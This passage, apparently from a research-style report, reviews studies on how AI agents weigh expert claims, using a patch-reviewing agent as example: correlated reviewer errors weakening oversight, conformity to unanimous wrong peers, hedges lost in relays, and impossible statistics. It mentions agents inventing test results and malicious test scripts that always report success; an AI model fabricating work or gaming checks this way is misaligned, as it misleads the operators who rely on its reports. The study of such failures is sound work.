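Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the agreement accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Without that correction, two good models would look similar just because both are usually right. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Neither study tested the models of late 2026, but if the trend has continued, better reviewers will make fewer mistakes, and a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared.

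Both studies also found bias in models that grade other models. In Kim and colleagues' data, a grader overestimated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

### Does a reviewer from another company help?

Suppose one reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of dangerous patches and another 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of dangerous patches. If the second reviewer's errors all fall among the first's, both accept 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

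joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

At ρ = 0.3, the two reviewers jointly accept about 2.5% of dangerous patches, five times the independent rate.

Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs of models from a set of 15 open-weight models. They used each model's internal activity, rather than its written answer, to judge whether it accepted a claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so operators should test specific pairs rather than choose by model family. Adding a more accurate second reviewer may help more than adding one that is less similar to the first.

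Measuring joint errors normally requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some without them. An operator could ask each reviewer separately whether it accepts "the old attack still works" and "the old attack no longer works". A reviewer that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two reviewers that do so share an error. The method can't detect two reviewers that consistently give the same wrong verdict, which is the most serious failure for the patch-merging agent.

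### Models facing a unanimous group

A model that understood all this would discount agreement unless it had reason to think the other systems had reached their answers independently. The four small models that Qu and colleagues tested in June 2026 did not do this. Each answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, then read messages from six simulated peers and answered again. The peers named an answer but gave no reasons. In the baseline condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In one of the other two conditions, all six chose the right answer, and in the other, all six chose the same wrong one.

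Harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when they unanimously gave the right one. Each arrow in the table runs from the baseline to the unanimous group.

| Model | Right answers lost, peers all wrong (%) | Wrong answers corrected, peers all right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 |
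| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 |
| All four | 15.6 → 62.9 | 32.7 → 51.5 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them, but note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may have limited how much the peers could help. The baseline also exaggerates the contrast because its split peers favored the right answer, which had three votes while no wrong answer had more than one. These peers were therefore already correcting some errors and protecting some right answers. The final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer together than the increases from the baseline.

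The averages also hide two opposite habits. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, right or wrong, and Gemma mostly ignored it.

Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" mattered less than unanimity. When peers were split, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When peers were unanimous, it raised each rate by only two or three percentage points. In another test, between one and five of the six peers had titles and backed one answer, while the rest backed another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. However, each additional title also moved a vote to that answer, so the increase can't be attributed to titles alone.

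When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%. These figures combine the conditions with and without titles. Step-by-step reasoning also made the models accept fewer corrections, as did asking them to reconsider. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning stays in the conversation and anchors the model to its first answer, right or wrong.

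### How a claim spreads

Agents in a larger system often see one another's messages, so a claim from one source can reach the patch-merging agent through several others. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked this in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents over ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. In some of the 4,400 runs, one agent argued for a policy statement, and in the others a second agent argued against it. After every round, the experimenters measured how much each remaining agent agreed with the statement.

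In the runs with two opposed persuaders, reading a persuader's posts predicted how an agent's view would move next. Reading posts that other agents had passed on was also associated with that movement, but less strongly. Agents with no instruction to persuade anyone were therefore spreading the persuaders' views, and they rarely mentioned that their own views had changed. An agent that counted these agents as separate supporters would be counting the same persuader several times.

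A lone persuader generally pulled the group towards its position. When an opposing persuader was also present, the group ended up close to the view the underlying model held before it had read anything. Agents built on one model can therefore hear both sides and still settle on the opinion they started with, which an outsider might mistake for the result of careful discussion. The experiment used policy questions without right answers, so it can't show whether false claims spread more easily than true ones.

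### One agent that checked, against five that did not

Suppose five reviewers call the patch safe after reading its description. A sixth says it ran the original attack against the patched program and the attack worked. Should the agent side with the five?

If each of the five reviewers is right 80% of the time and the sixth is right 95% of the time, the sixth reviewer's verdict alone gives odds of 19 to 1 that the patch is dangerous. How much the other five's view should count depends on how they reached it. The middle row of the table uses the correlation from Kohli's panel, which makes five reviewers equivalent to about 1.95 votes. That row is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective votes was not designed for multiplying odds.

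| The five reviewers' errors | Odds on "safe" from the five | Odds after hearing the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 54 to 1 that it is safe |
| Correlated as in Kohli's panel | about 15 to 1 | about 1.3 to 1 that it is dangerous |
| Identical | 4 to 1 | about 5 to 1 that it is dangerous |

Goldman allows for this result: a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

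The 80% figure is also too high for reviewers that have read only a description. If a bad patch comes with the same reassuring description as a good one, these reviewers can't tell the two apart, and agreement among five of them adds no evidence even if they never communicated. The agent should therefore ask what each reviewer looked at before counting votes.

The dissenter's verdict deserves more weight only if it ran the test, and agents sometimes report work they didn't do. Suppose there is an even chance that the sixth reviewer invented the test, and that an invented result is equally likely to be "safe" or "dangerous" whatever the patch. Its verdict then favors "dangerous" by only about 2.6 to 1, while the five identical reviewers favor "safe" by 4 to 1. So the agent shouldn't side with a dissenter just because it claims to have checked. It should ask for the attack code and run it,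 which takes a few minutes. If the attack works again, the five approvals no longer matter.

Qu and colleagues likewise advise designers to treat peer answers as claims to check, and to start checking when the answers conflict. That rule would trigger a check here because one reviewer dissented. It would miss a faulty patch that all six approved, so the operator should also test some unanimously approved patches.

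## Questions about the claim: what was said and what supports it

The patch-merging agent can look into the specialist's record, its honesty and its agreement with other reviewers without reading the review. Walton's other two questions are about what the specialist asserted in the review and what evidence it had.

### What did the source actually say?

An agent often gets an expert's opinion second-hand. Suppose a specialist writes, "The original attack failed against build 41. I didn't test the login page." A lead agent shortens this to "security review passed", and the merging agent takes it to mean the patch is safe. The merging agent is about to act on a claim the specialist never made, even though nobody invented anything.

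Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured what happens to a text as models relay it. They sent a 195-word news article about a library renovation down a chain of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next one. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 tracked details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 relays. The city's name always survived, but percentages, quotations and hedges (phrases such as "likely to") usually didn't. Hedges had a half-life of a single relay. When a final agent wrote the message up for a human reader, it didn't recover the lost details.

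Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that relaying inflates certainty, because claims often lose their hedges along the way. The evidence for this is weak, since the article contained only two hedges, and in their next experiment relaying moved messages toward moderate confidence instead. They relayed ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored how assertive each one was from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended up near 4.4. Tentative versions became up to 1.8 points more assertive, and assertive ones became up to 2.6 points milder. The receiver of a moderately confident message at the end of a long chain therefore can't tell whether it started as a guess or as a near-certainty.

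Few real messages pass through 100 agents, but hedges disappear so early that even two or three relays may do damage. The experiments used only one instruction, which was to share "the important parts", and an instruction to keep every qualification might work better.

A summary can also widen a claim without dropping a hedge. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats a change from past to present tense as one sign of this. Changing "the attack failed" to "the attack fails", for example, extends the result of one test to tests that nobody has run. The study counts a summary as an overgeneralisation if it draws a general conclusion where the original drew only restricted ones. An agent could compare a relayed verdict with the specialist's own message in the same way.

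Checking what a specialist said requires its original message, so the simplest safeguard is for every agent that relays the claim to attach that message. It also helps if the specialist says upfront which build it tested, how it tested it, and what it left out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that in controlled tasks, one compact message could work as well as an exchange of questions and replies. But models sometimes struggled to use even a complete message, so including the evidence does not guarantee that it will affect the decision.

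### Grounds the agent can check

If the specialist writes only "the patch is safe", it has given no grounds. If it adds "I ran the original attack and it failed", it has given grounds, but the agent can't check them without the attack code. If it attaches the code and the build number, the agent can repeat the test. Either of the last two replies would satisfy Walton's question about backup evidence, although the one with the code is much more useful.

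A specialist's stated grounds are evidence even if the agent can't check them, as long as the specialist is more likely to report them when they are true. If a reviewer mentions a successful test in every approval, the mention adds no evidence beyond the approval itself. Models may give too much credit to reports they can't check, as several did when users cited textbooks that the models could not open.

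If the agent can completely check the grounds for a claim, the source's expertise is irrelevant. The clearest examples come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable version and that written drafts had run to more than 250,000 pages. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof of this kind is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

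A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. None of these people had to decide how good a mathematician Claude is or understand the argument. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that understanding it will take some time.

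The checker would treat a beginner's proof the same way. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes how a self-confessed "math noob" used AI to get a Lean proof of a conjecture that had been open for 50 years. The proof passed the mechanical checks, but Abramov relied on people who knew the field to judge whether the code stated the right conjecture.

### The right theorem, or a similar one?

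A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid for the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the basic theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a highest point. A careless translation into Lean can turn this into the statement that for every point there is some point at least as high. That is trivially true, since every point is as high as itself, and the checker would accept a proof of it.

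Mismatches happen in practice, and not always through error. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that readers need to run several tests before they rely on such AI-written code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, he counts around 38 of 290 theorems whose code doesn't even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, so a reader who took "with Lean code" to mean that a machine had checked the headline theorem would have misunderstood what was claimed.

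The check of the statement was unusually strong for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. The verifiers still needed human expertise, but only for one short statement rather than 17 million lines of code.

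Translating a claim is more likely to distort it when the claim is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system had silently corrected a student's small mistake because the step would not otherwise compile. An agent that writes its own test of a specialist's vague claim could correct the claim in the same way, and then credit the specialist with something it never said.

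The agent has no vetted definition of "safe" to use. Repeating the original attack can show that this attack now fails on this build, but a slight variation might still work. The agent also can't simply trust the specialist's test script, since a faulty or malicious script could report success whatever the patch did. The Lean verifiers guarded against this by running their checks on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. Similarly, the agent's operator could supply the attack code and run it in an isolated environment.

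### Impossible statistics in a message thread

Even if an agent can't repeat a test, it can sometimes tell that the reported result is impossible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied whether models use evidence that a claim is impossible. In each trial, a model read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own best estimate. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party such as a customer. The threads covered venture capital, marketing and public health. Pradhan and Goley tested six models over more than a million trials: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

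The analyst sometimes gave only a number. In other versions the analyst described a suitable method, either without statistics, with valid ones or with impossible ones. The remaining versions used impressive jargon about a method that didn't suit the task. The impossible statistics differed by domain:

- In venture capital, the analyst estimated from 2,400 accounts that a company kept 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 1.7 percentage points. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would take about 8 million accounts.
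- In marketing, the analyst compared sales across 14 regions, with advertising in some and not in others. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions in half, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003.
- In public health, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling at about 0.75 because both measurements are noisy. They also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so this figure is perhaps better described as wildly implausible than as impossible.

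The researchers first showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. All six models identified the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. Five caught the correlation flaw in 75–97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 caught it in 20%. The models mostly missed the p-value flaw, with detection rates from 0 to 23%.

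In the full thread, Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others).

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a bare number or an unsuitable method had little influence, while a suitable method had a lot. Adding valid statistics to the suitable method increased its influence further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. When asked to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time and the analyst with a bare number 7–36% of the time.

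The results differed by domain, however. The table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over threads with different amounts of agreement. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%. Each cell shows the share for a suitable method with no statistics, with valid statistics and with impossible statistics.

| Model | Venture capital (%) | Marketing (%) | Public health (%) |
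|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 / 72 / 60 | 66 / 77 / 80 | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 66 / 44 | 77 / 87 / 88 | 76 / 84 / 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 / 48 / 43 | 58 / 76 / 79 | 51 / 62 / 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 / 62 / 46 | 67 / 72 / 76 | 61 / 69 / 76 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35 / 65 / 51 | 65 / 92 / 92 | 74 / 90 / 95 |
| Qwen 32B | 33 / 44 / 40 | 52 / 56 / 58 | 55 / 63 / 65 |

In venture capital, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit beyond what they gave the method alone, which is close to what Pradhan and Goley think a rational reader would do. In marketing, the models couldn't find the flaw even when they looked for it, so their trust in the thread reflects an inability to recognize the flaw more than a failure to check for it. Public health gives the strongest evidence that a model can be able to find a flaw but not use that ability. Opus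 named the flaw in 96% of its reviews, yet in the thread it gave the analyst more weight with the implausible correlation than with the valid one.

The comparison has a weakness because the task changed along with the setting. The review prompt included an instruction to look for statistical problems, while the thread included only a request for an estimate. Pradhan and Goley partly dealt with this by adding instructions to the thread.

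### A checklist that names the flaw

They tried three system prompts when the analyst was the only dissenter. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. Another told the model to check that each source's statistics were internally consistent. The most specific was a checklist of the exact tests to apply, such as checking the width of the confidence interval and the lowest possible p-value. An operator normally couldn't write this checklist, because it requires knowing the flaw in advance, so its result is roughly the best that prompting could achieve. The table gives the analyst's influence score without and with the checklist.

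| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the checklist produced "blanket skepticism" is too strong. The checklist did reduce trust in good evidence in the three strongest models, and Sonnet's drop of 0.30 is large. But the impossible statistics lost more influence than the valid ones in all three, and the gap between the two widened in all six models. In Opus it grew from 0.01 to 0.22. OLMo and Qwen became more trusting of both kinds of evidence.

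The results for the more realistic prompt, about internal consistency, fit their conclusion better. Opus became more selective, as the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05. In the other five models, the two kinds of evidence lost about the same amount of influence.

### Inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo using probes, simple formulas that predict one fact from the numbers a model computes as it reads. They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score was 1. A probe for whether the analyst's method was legitimate scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo.

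When the models read the analyst's claim alone, probes for the statistics did much better, averaging 0.87 and 0.88. These averages count consistently reversed answers as successes, because the signal pointed the opposite way in public health. The probes could therefore detect something about the flaw when the models saw the claim by itself, but could hardly detect it in the thread. The models might still have carried a signal there that was too complex for these probes to find.

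In a further test, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's supporting text, then restored it one layer at a time to see how much of the original answer came back. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. The supporting text had a large effect on the answer when the analyst was alone and very little when most sources agreed with the analyst. Fabricated evidence would therefore help a source most when it is the lone dissenter. The test skipped the model's written reasoning, so it can't show what happens when a model thinks at length before it answers.

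### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

In their written reasoning, models that noticed a flaw in the analyst's claim often endorsed the analyst anyway. The five models whose reasoning was available questioned the impossible interval in the venture capital threads 12–29% of the time, and questioned the statistics in the other domains at most 6% of the time. Sonnet questioned the interval most often, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those cases. Haiku endorsed the analyst in 77% of the cases where it questioned the interval. In one thread, Sonnet called the interval "suspicious", but gave the analyst "significant weight" and settled on 52–55%. The analyst had said 49% and the other sources about 82%, so the analyst's influence was between 0.82 and 0.91.

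It can be reasonable to keep some trust in an estimate after noticing a flaw. An impossible interval weakens the support for the estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, since the analyst might have mistyped one figure in an otherwise careful study. Still, someone who reports an impossible result may have made other mistakes, and an influence of 0.82 makes very little allowance for that.

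This means that a model using any method built on critical questions can ask the right question, answer it correctly and then ignore the answer when it decides. A developer who graded models on their questions would give Sonnet's reasoning a good mark. The grade should depend on whether the final decision changes when the evidence is bad and stays the same when the evidence is good. The advice ratings Robinson and colleagues collected suggest that prompting the question is still worthwhile, but a prompt doesn't guarantee that the answer will affect the decision.

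In Carneades, an argument fails if its backup evidence doesn't survive questioning, so the agent can't call the evidence suspicious and still rely on it. An operator could enforce this rule by having one model examine the specialist's evidence without seeing the other messages, and having an ordinary program block the merge if the evidence fails.

Before blocking a merge, the program would need the reviewing model to name a specific flaw that the program could confirm, for example by calculating the margin of error from the sample size. A complaint alone wouldn't be enough, because the models in Pradhan and Goley's test complained about every valid claim too. This kind of check works for statistics and for tests that the program can repeat. If the specialist's only evidence is "I read the code carefully", there is nothing to calculate or repeat, so the agent has to run its own tests or leave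 the patch unmerged.

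## Can language models recognise the argument and ask the questions?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided what the model should check. An agent working alone has to recognise an appeal to expertise and then work out what to ask. Argument mining, the automatic detection and analysis of arguments in text, has a task for each step. In scheme classification, a model reads an argument and names the scheme it uses. In critical-question generation, a model reads a text and writes questions that could expose a weakness in its arguments.

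The patch-merging agent can easily recognise an appeal to expertise when a message comes from an agent that its system prompt calls a security specialist. The appeal is harder to recognise when it appears as "security review passed" in a note attached to the code, because the phrase relies on an expert without naming one. If the patch-merging agent takes the phrase as plain fact, it has no reason to ask who did the review or what it covered.

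### How people label schemes

In *EthiX*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil collected 686 arguments on 22 ethical topics from Kialo, a moderated debating website. They labelled each one using a decision key, a series of two-way choices that begins with whether the argument relies on a source's opinion or character. "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" relies on a source's opinion, and is one of 81 arguments they labelled as expert opinion.

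Annotating the arguments is hard because writers often leave out the conclusion. In 52% of cases, the annotator had to infer it from the debate. Some arguments also fit two schemes. One writer argued that banning abortion wouldn't work because the war on drugs had failed, which could be an argument from example or from analogy.

The team trained a second annotator, who labelled about 13% of the collection. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It corrects for chance in the same way as Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models. This level of agreement is normal for argument mining, but it means a model can lose marks for an answer that a trained person would also have given.

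The category of expert opinion is also loosely defined. One argument labelled as expert opinion cites a 2006 survey of mental disorders among American prisoners but mentions no expert. The label makes sense only if the reader assumes that experts ran the survey. By that standard, "the scanner found no vulnerabilities" is also an appeal to expertise.

### Seven models name the scheme

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (2025), Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tested seven models, all of them now old. They scored each scheme by F1, which combines precision (the share of arguments given a label that deserved it) and recall (the share of arguments deserving the label that got it):

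F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The scores below are averages over the schemes. The prompt contained two examples and a short description of each scheme. The last column covers arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote to fit the schemes.

| Model | Human arguments, seven schemes | Human arguments, four schemes | Generated arguments, four schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
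| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Grok-2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

On the full set of human arguments, models misclassified expert opinion more often than any other scheme except cause to effect, mostly mistaking it for an argument from example or from consequences. This is probably because an expert's claim often contains another argument. "We should wear masks because WHO says so" can be read as recommending masks for their good effects, with the WHO merely passing this on. An agent could easily make the same mistake when a specialist writes "merge this, it stops the attack", and it would then ask about the effects of merging but never about the specialist.

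Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help most models. Without examples, it lowered Claude's score from 0.56 to 0.50. Examples helped more than definitions did.

The scores on generated arguments were near-perfect because those arguments spelled out every premise, down to "Dr. Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience". An AI specialist's messages are generated too, but agents don't normally write so explicitly, so the scores may not carry over. An operator could require every reviewer to fill in a form stating its speciality, its exact claim and its grounds. The receiver would then have little left to recognise.

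Language models do worse on less orderly text. Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, had GPT-4o-mini sort arguments into four schemes, which did not include expert opinion. It scored 0.63 on the Kialo arguments but 0.44 on a televised presidential debate. Taking the model through the annotators' decision key one choice at a time lowered the scores to 0.44 and 0.33, partly because an early mistake can't be undone. Each test had only 40 arguments, so these figures are rough.

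### The first attempt at generating questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) introduced the second task in *Critical Questions Generation*. They used two methods to produce questions about 21 speeches from the 2016 American presidential debates and *Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme. First, they filled in Walton's templates by hand for each argument that earlier annotators had marked, which gave 129 questions. Second, they asked two small models of the time, Llama 2 and Zephyr, for critical questions about each whole speech.

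The models wrote 495 questions. The researchers threw out those that brought in new topics, attacked positions the speaker didn't hold, or could have been asked about any argument. They matched the rest to the marked arguments and asked about each pair, "Can the answer to this question diminish the acceptability of the argument?" In a trial, two annotators' agreement on this judgement scored 0.65. Only 137 questions (28%) remained. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt made both models worse. Zephyr's share of relevant questions fell from 68% to 29%, largely because it began writing generic questions such as "What assumptions is the argument making?"

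The two methods produced different kinds of question. About 16% of the models' valid questions asked what a term meant, which none of the templates did. But only 6 of the 207 questions from the models (3%) asked about the source, compared with 14 of the 129 from theory (11%). This looks like a serious gap for an agent that has to question a specialist.

That difference would be statistically significant on a simple test (p < 0.01), but the test assumes independent observations, and the 207 question-argument pairs contain only 137 different questions about 21 speeches. The comparison is also uneven, because a template produces its source questions automatically whenever its scheme appears, whereas the models chose what to ask about a whole speech and their questions then had to pass a filter.

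Only one of the 60 marked arguments in the sample was an appeal to expert opinion. The template for that scheme has eight entries, so at least six of the 14 source questions came from other schemes, such as attacks on an opponent's character. The study suggests that two early models rarely asked about sources in political talk, where the source was rarely the issue. One case is too few to show how often they would ask about the source when someone cited an expert. Using the full collections wouldn't have helped much, because they contain only eight appeals to expert opinion among about 500 labelled arguments.

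### Five thousand labelled questions

A year later, *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) introduced a much larger dataset of 220 texts and 4,976 questions. The texts came from the same two sources, plus Reddit comments on the debates and an online consultation about airline rules. The questions came from Walton's templates and from Llama 3 70B.

Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation labelled 61% of the questions *useful*, meaning the answer could challenge an argument in the text. They labelled 23% *unhelpful*, meaning valid but unlikely to challenge an argument, and 16% *invalid*, meaning unable to challenge one. After three rounds of revising the guidelines, the annotators' kappa was 0.54. If both annotators used the labels in these proportions, they would agree by chance 45% of the time, so this kappa means they agreed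 on roughly three questions in four.

To take the test, a model writes three questions about each of 34 texts whose labelled questions are not public. A program finds the labelled question closest to each new one and copies its label. If none is close enough, the new question counts as not useful. The researchers tried matching the questions with a measure of sentence similarity, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with Gemma 2 9B.

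None of the 11 models did very well. Averaged over the three methods, the share of useful questions was highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56.7%), followed by o4-mini (54.1%) and GPT-4o (53.7%), and lowest for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (41.8%). These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and models from late 2026 would probably score higher.

Half of the questions the Qwen2.5 models wrote followed one of two patterns, one of which was asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept asking what evidence supported a claim, but it was better at picking claims worth challenging. Asking for evidence would serve the patch-merging agent fairly well, since its best single question is "What did you check?" But this habit wouldn't prompt the agent to ask whether the specialist is competent with this kind of patch.

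The researchers also had models label questions directly, without reference questions for comparison. The models' agreement with people never exceeded 0.1, barely better than chance. One model, Prometheus 2, tended to invent reasons why a question was critical. For example, moderator Lester Holt had asked in the debate how to heal America's racial divide, and Prometheus approved a question about whether anyone had bridged such a divide before. The human annotator rejected it because it challenged nothing Holt had said and could have come from Holt himself.

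### Thirteen teams and one winner

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that used the same test set. Thirteen teams entered. Automatic scoring left some questions unmatched, and the organisers then labelled those in each team's best entry by hand. The table gives the percentage of useful questions before and after this step.

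| Entry | Automatic score | After human labelling |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 50.0 | 67.6 |
| COGNAC | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| StateCloud | 47.1 | 59.8 |
| DayDreamer | 55.9 | 58.8 |
| Organisers' better baseline (Gemma 2 9B) | 52.0 | 52.9 |

ELLIS Alicante would have finished behind the baseline if the organisers had used only the automatic score. Each entry had 102 questions, three on each of 34 texts. The program counted 51 of ELLIS Alicante's questions as useful and couldn't match about 28% to the reference set. People judged 18 of the unmatched questions useful, so most of them were good but had received no credit because they were new. COGNAC gained only one question from the human review, perhaps because it had used labelled questions about similar texts as examples and so wrote questions more like the reference set.

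The order at the top is uncertain because ELLIS Alicante beat COGNAC by only five questions, and the 95% interval around 67.6% runs from about 58% to 76%.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. One model wrote eight candidate questions, four with the text's argumentation schemes and their critical questions in the prompt and four without. A second model then picked the best three. In the winning entry, both models were GPT-4o. The team had designed the system around small models that run on a laptop, but that version's automatic score was only 36.3%.

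In their tests with the small models on the public data, 57.7% of questions were useful without the schemes and 56.5% with them, but merging the two sets before choosing questions raised this to 62.4%. Other teams also had mixed results. Three of the top four used schemes and reported a benefit, while two lower-placed teams saw too little gain to keep them, and one of these found that its questions became stiff and formulaic.

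The system in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025* (Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2025) followed the theory most closely. It filled in the premises and conclusion of each scheme, generated questions from the result and ranked them. It came fourth overall but did badly on arguments from expert opinion. Calvo Figueras and colleagues take this as a sign that performance depends heavily on the wording of the scheme's description. Pasting Walton's six questions into a prompt may therefore not be enough.

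Choosing among the candidates proved harder than producing them. Favero and colleagues compared their small judge with a random pick and with an "oracle" that could see the labels. The random pick got 55.9% useful questions, the judge 59.3% and the oracle 93.5%. The oracle's score is about what luck would produce, because if each of eight candidates has a 56% chance of being useful, at least three of them nearly always will be. The judge's small gain over chance is more informative, and it fits the indiscriminate criticism that Pradhan and Goley saw in their statistical reviews.

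Several systems also questioned the wrong person. When Holt accused Donald Trump of spreading a falsehood for years, many wrote questions for Trump that took Holt's side, although the task was to test Holt's argument. When a text included the message it was replying to, the systems sometimes challenged that earlier message instead. An agent reading a thread in which a lead agent quotes a specialist could easily make the same mistake.

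### Good questions that would score badly

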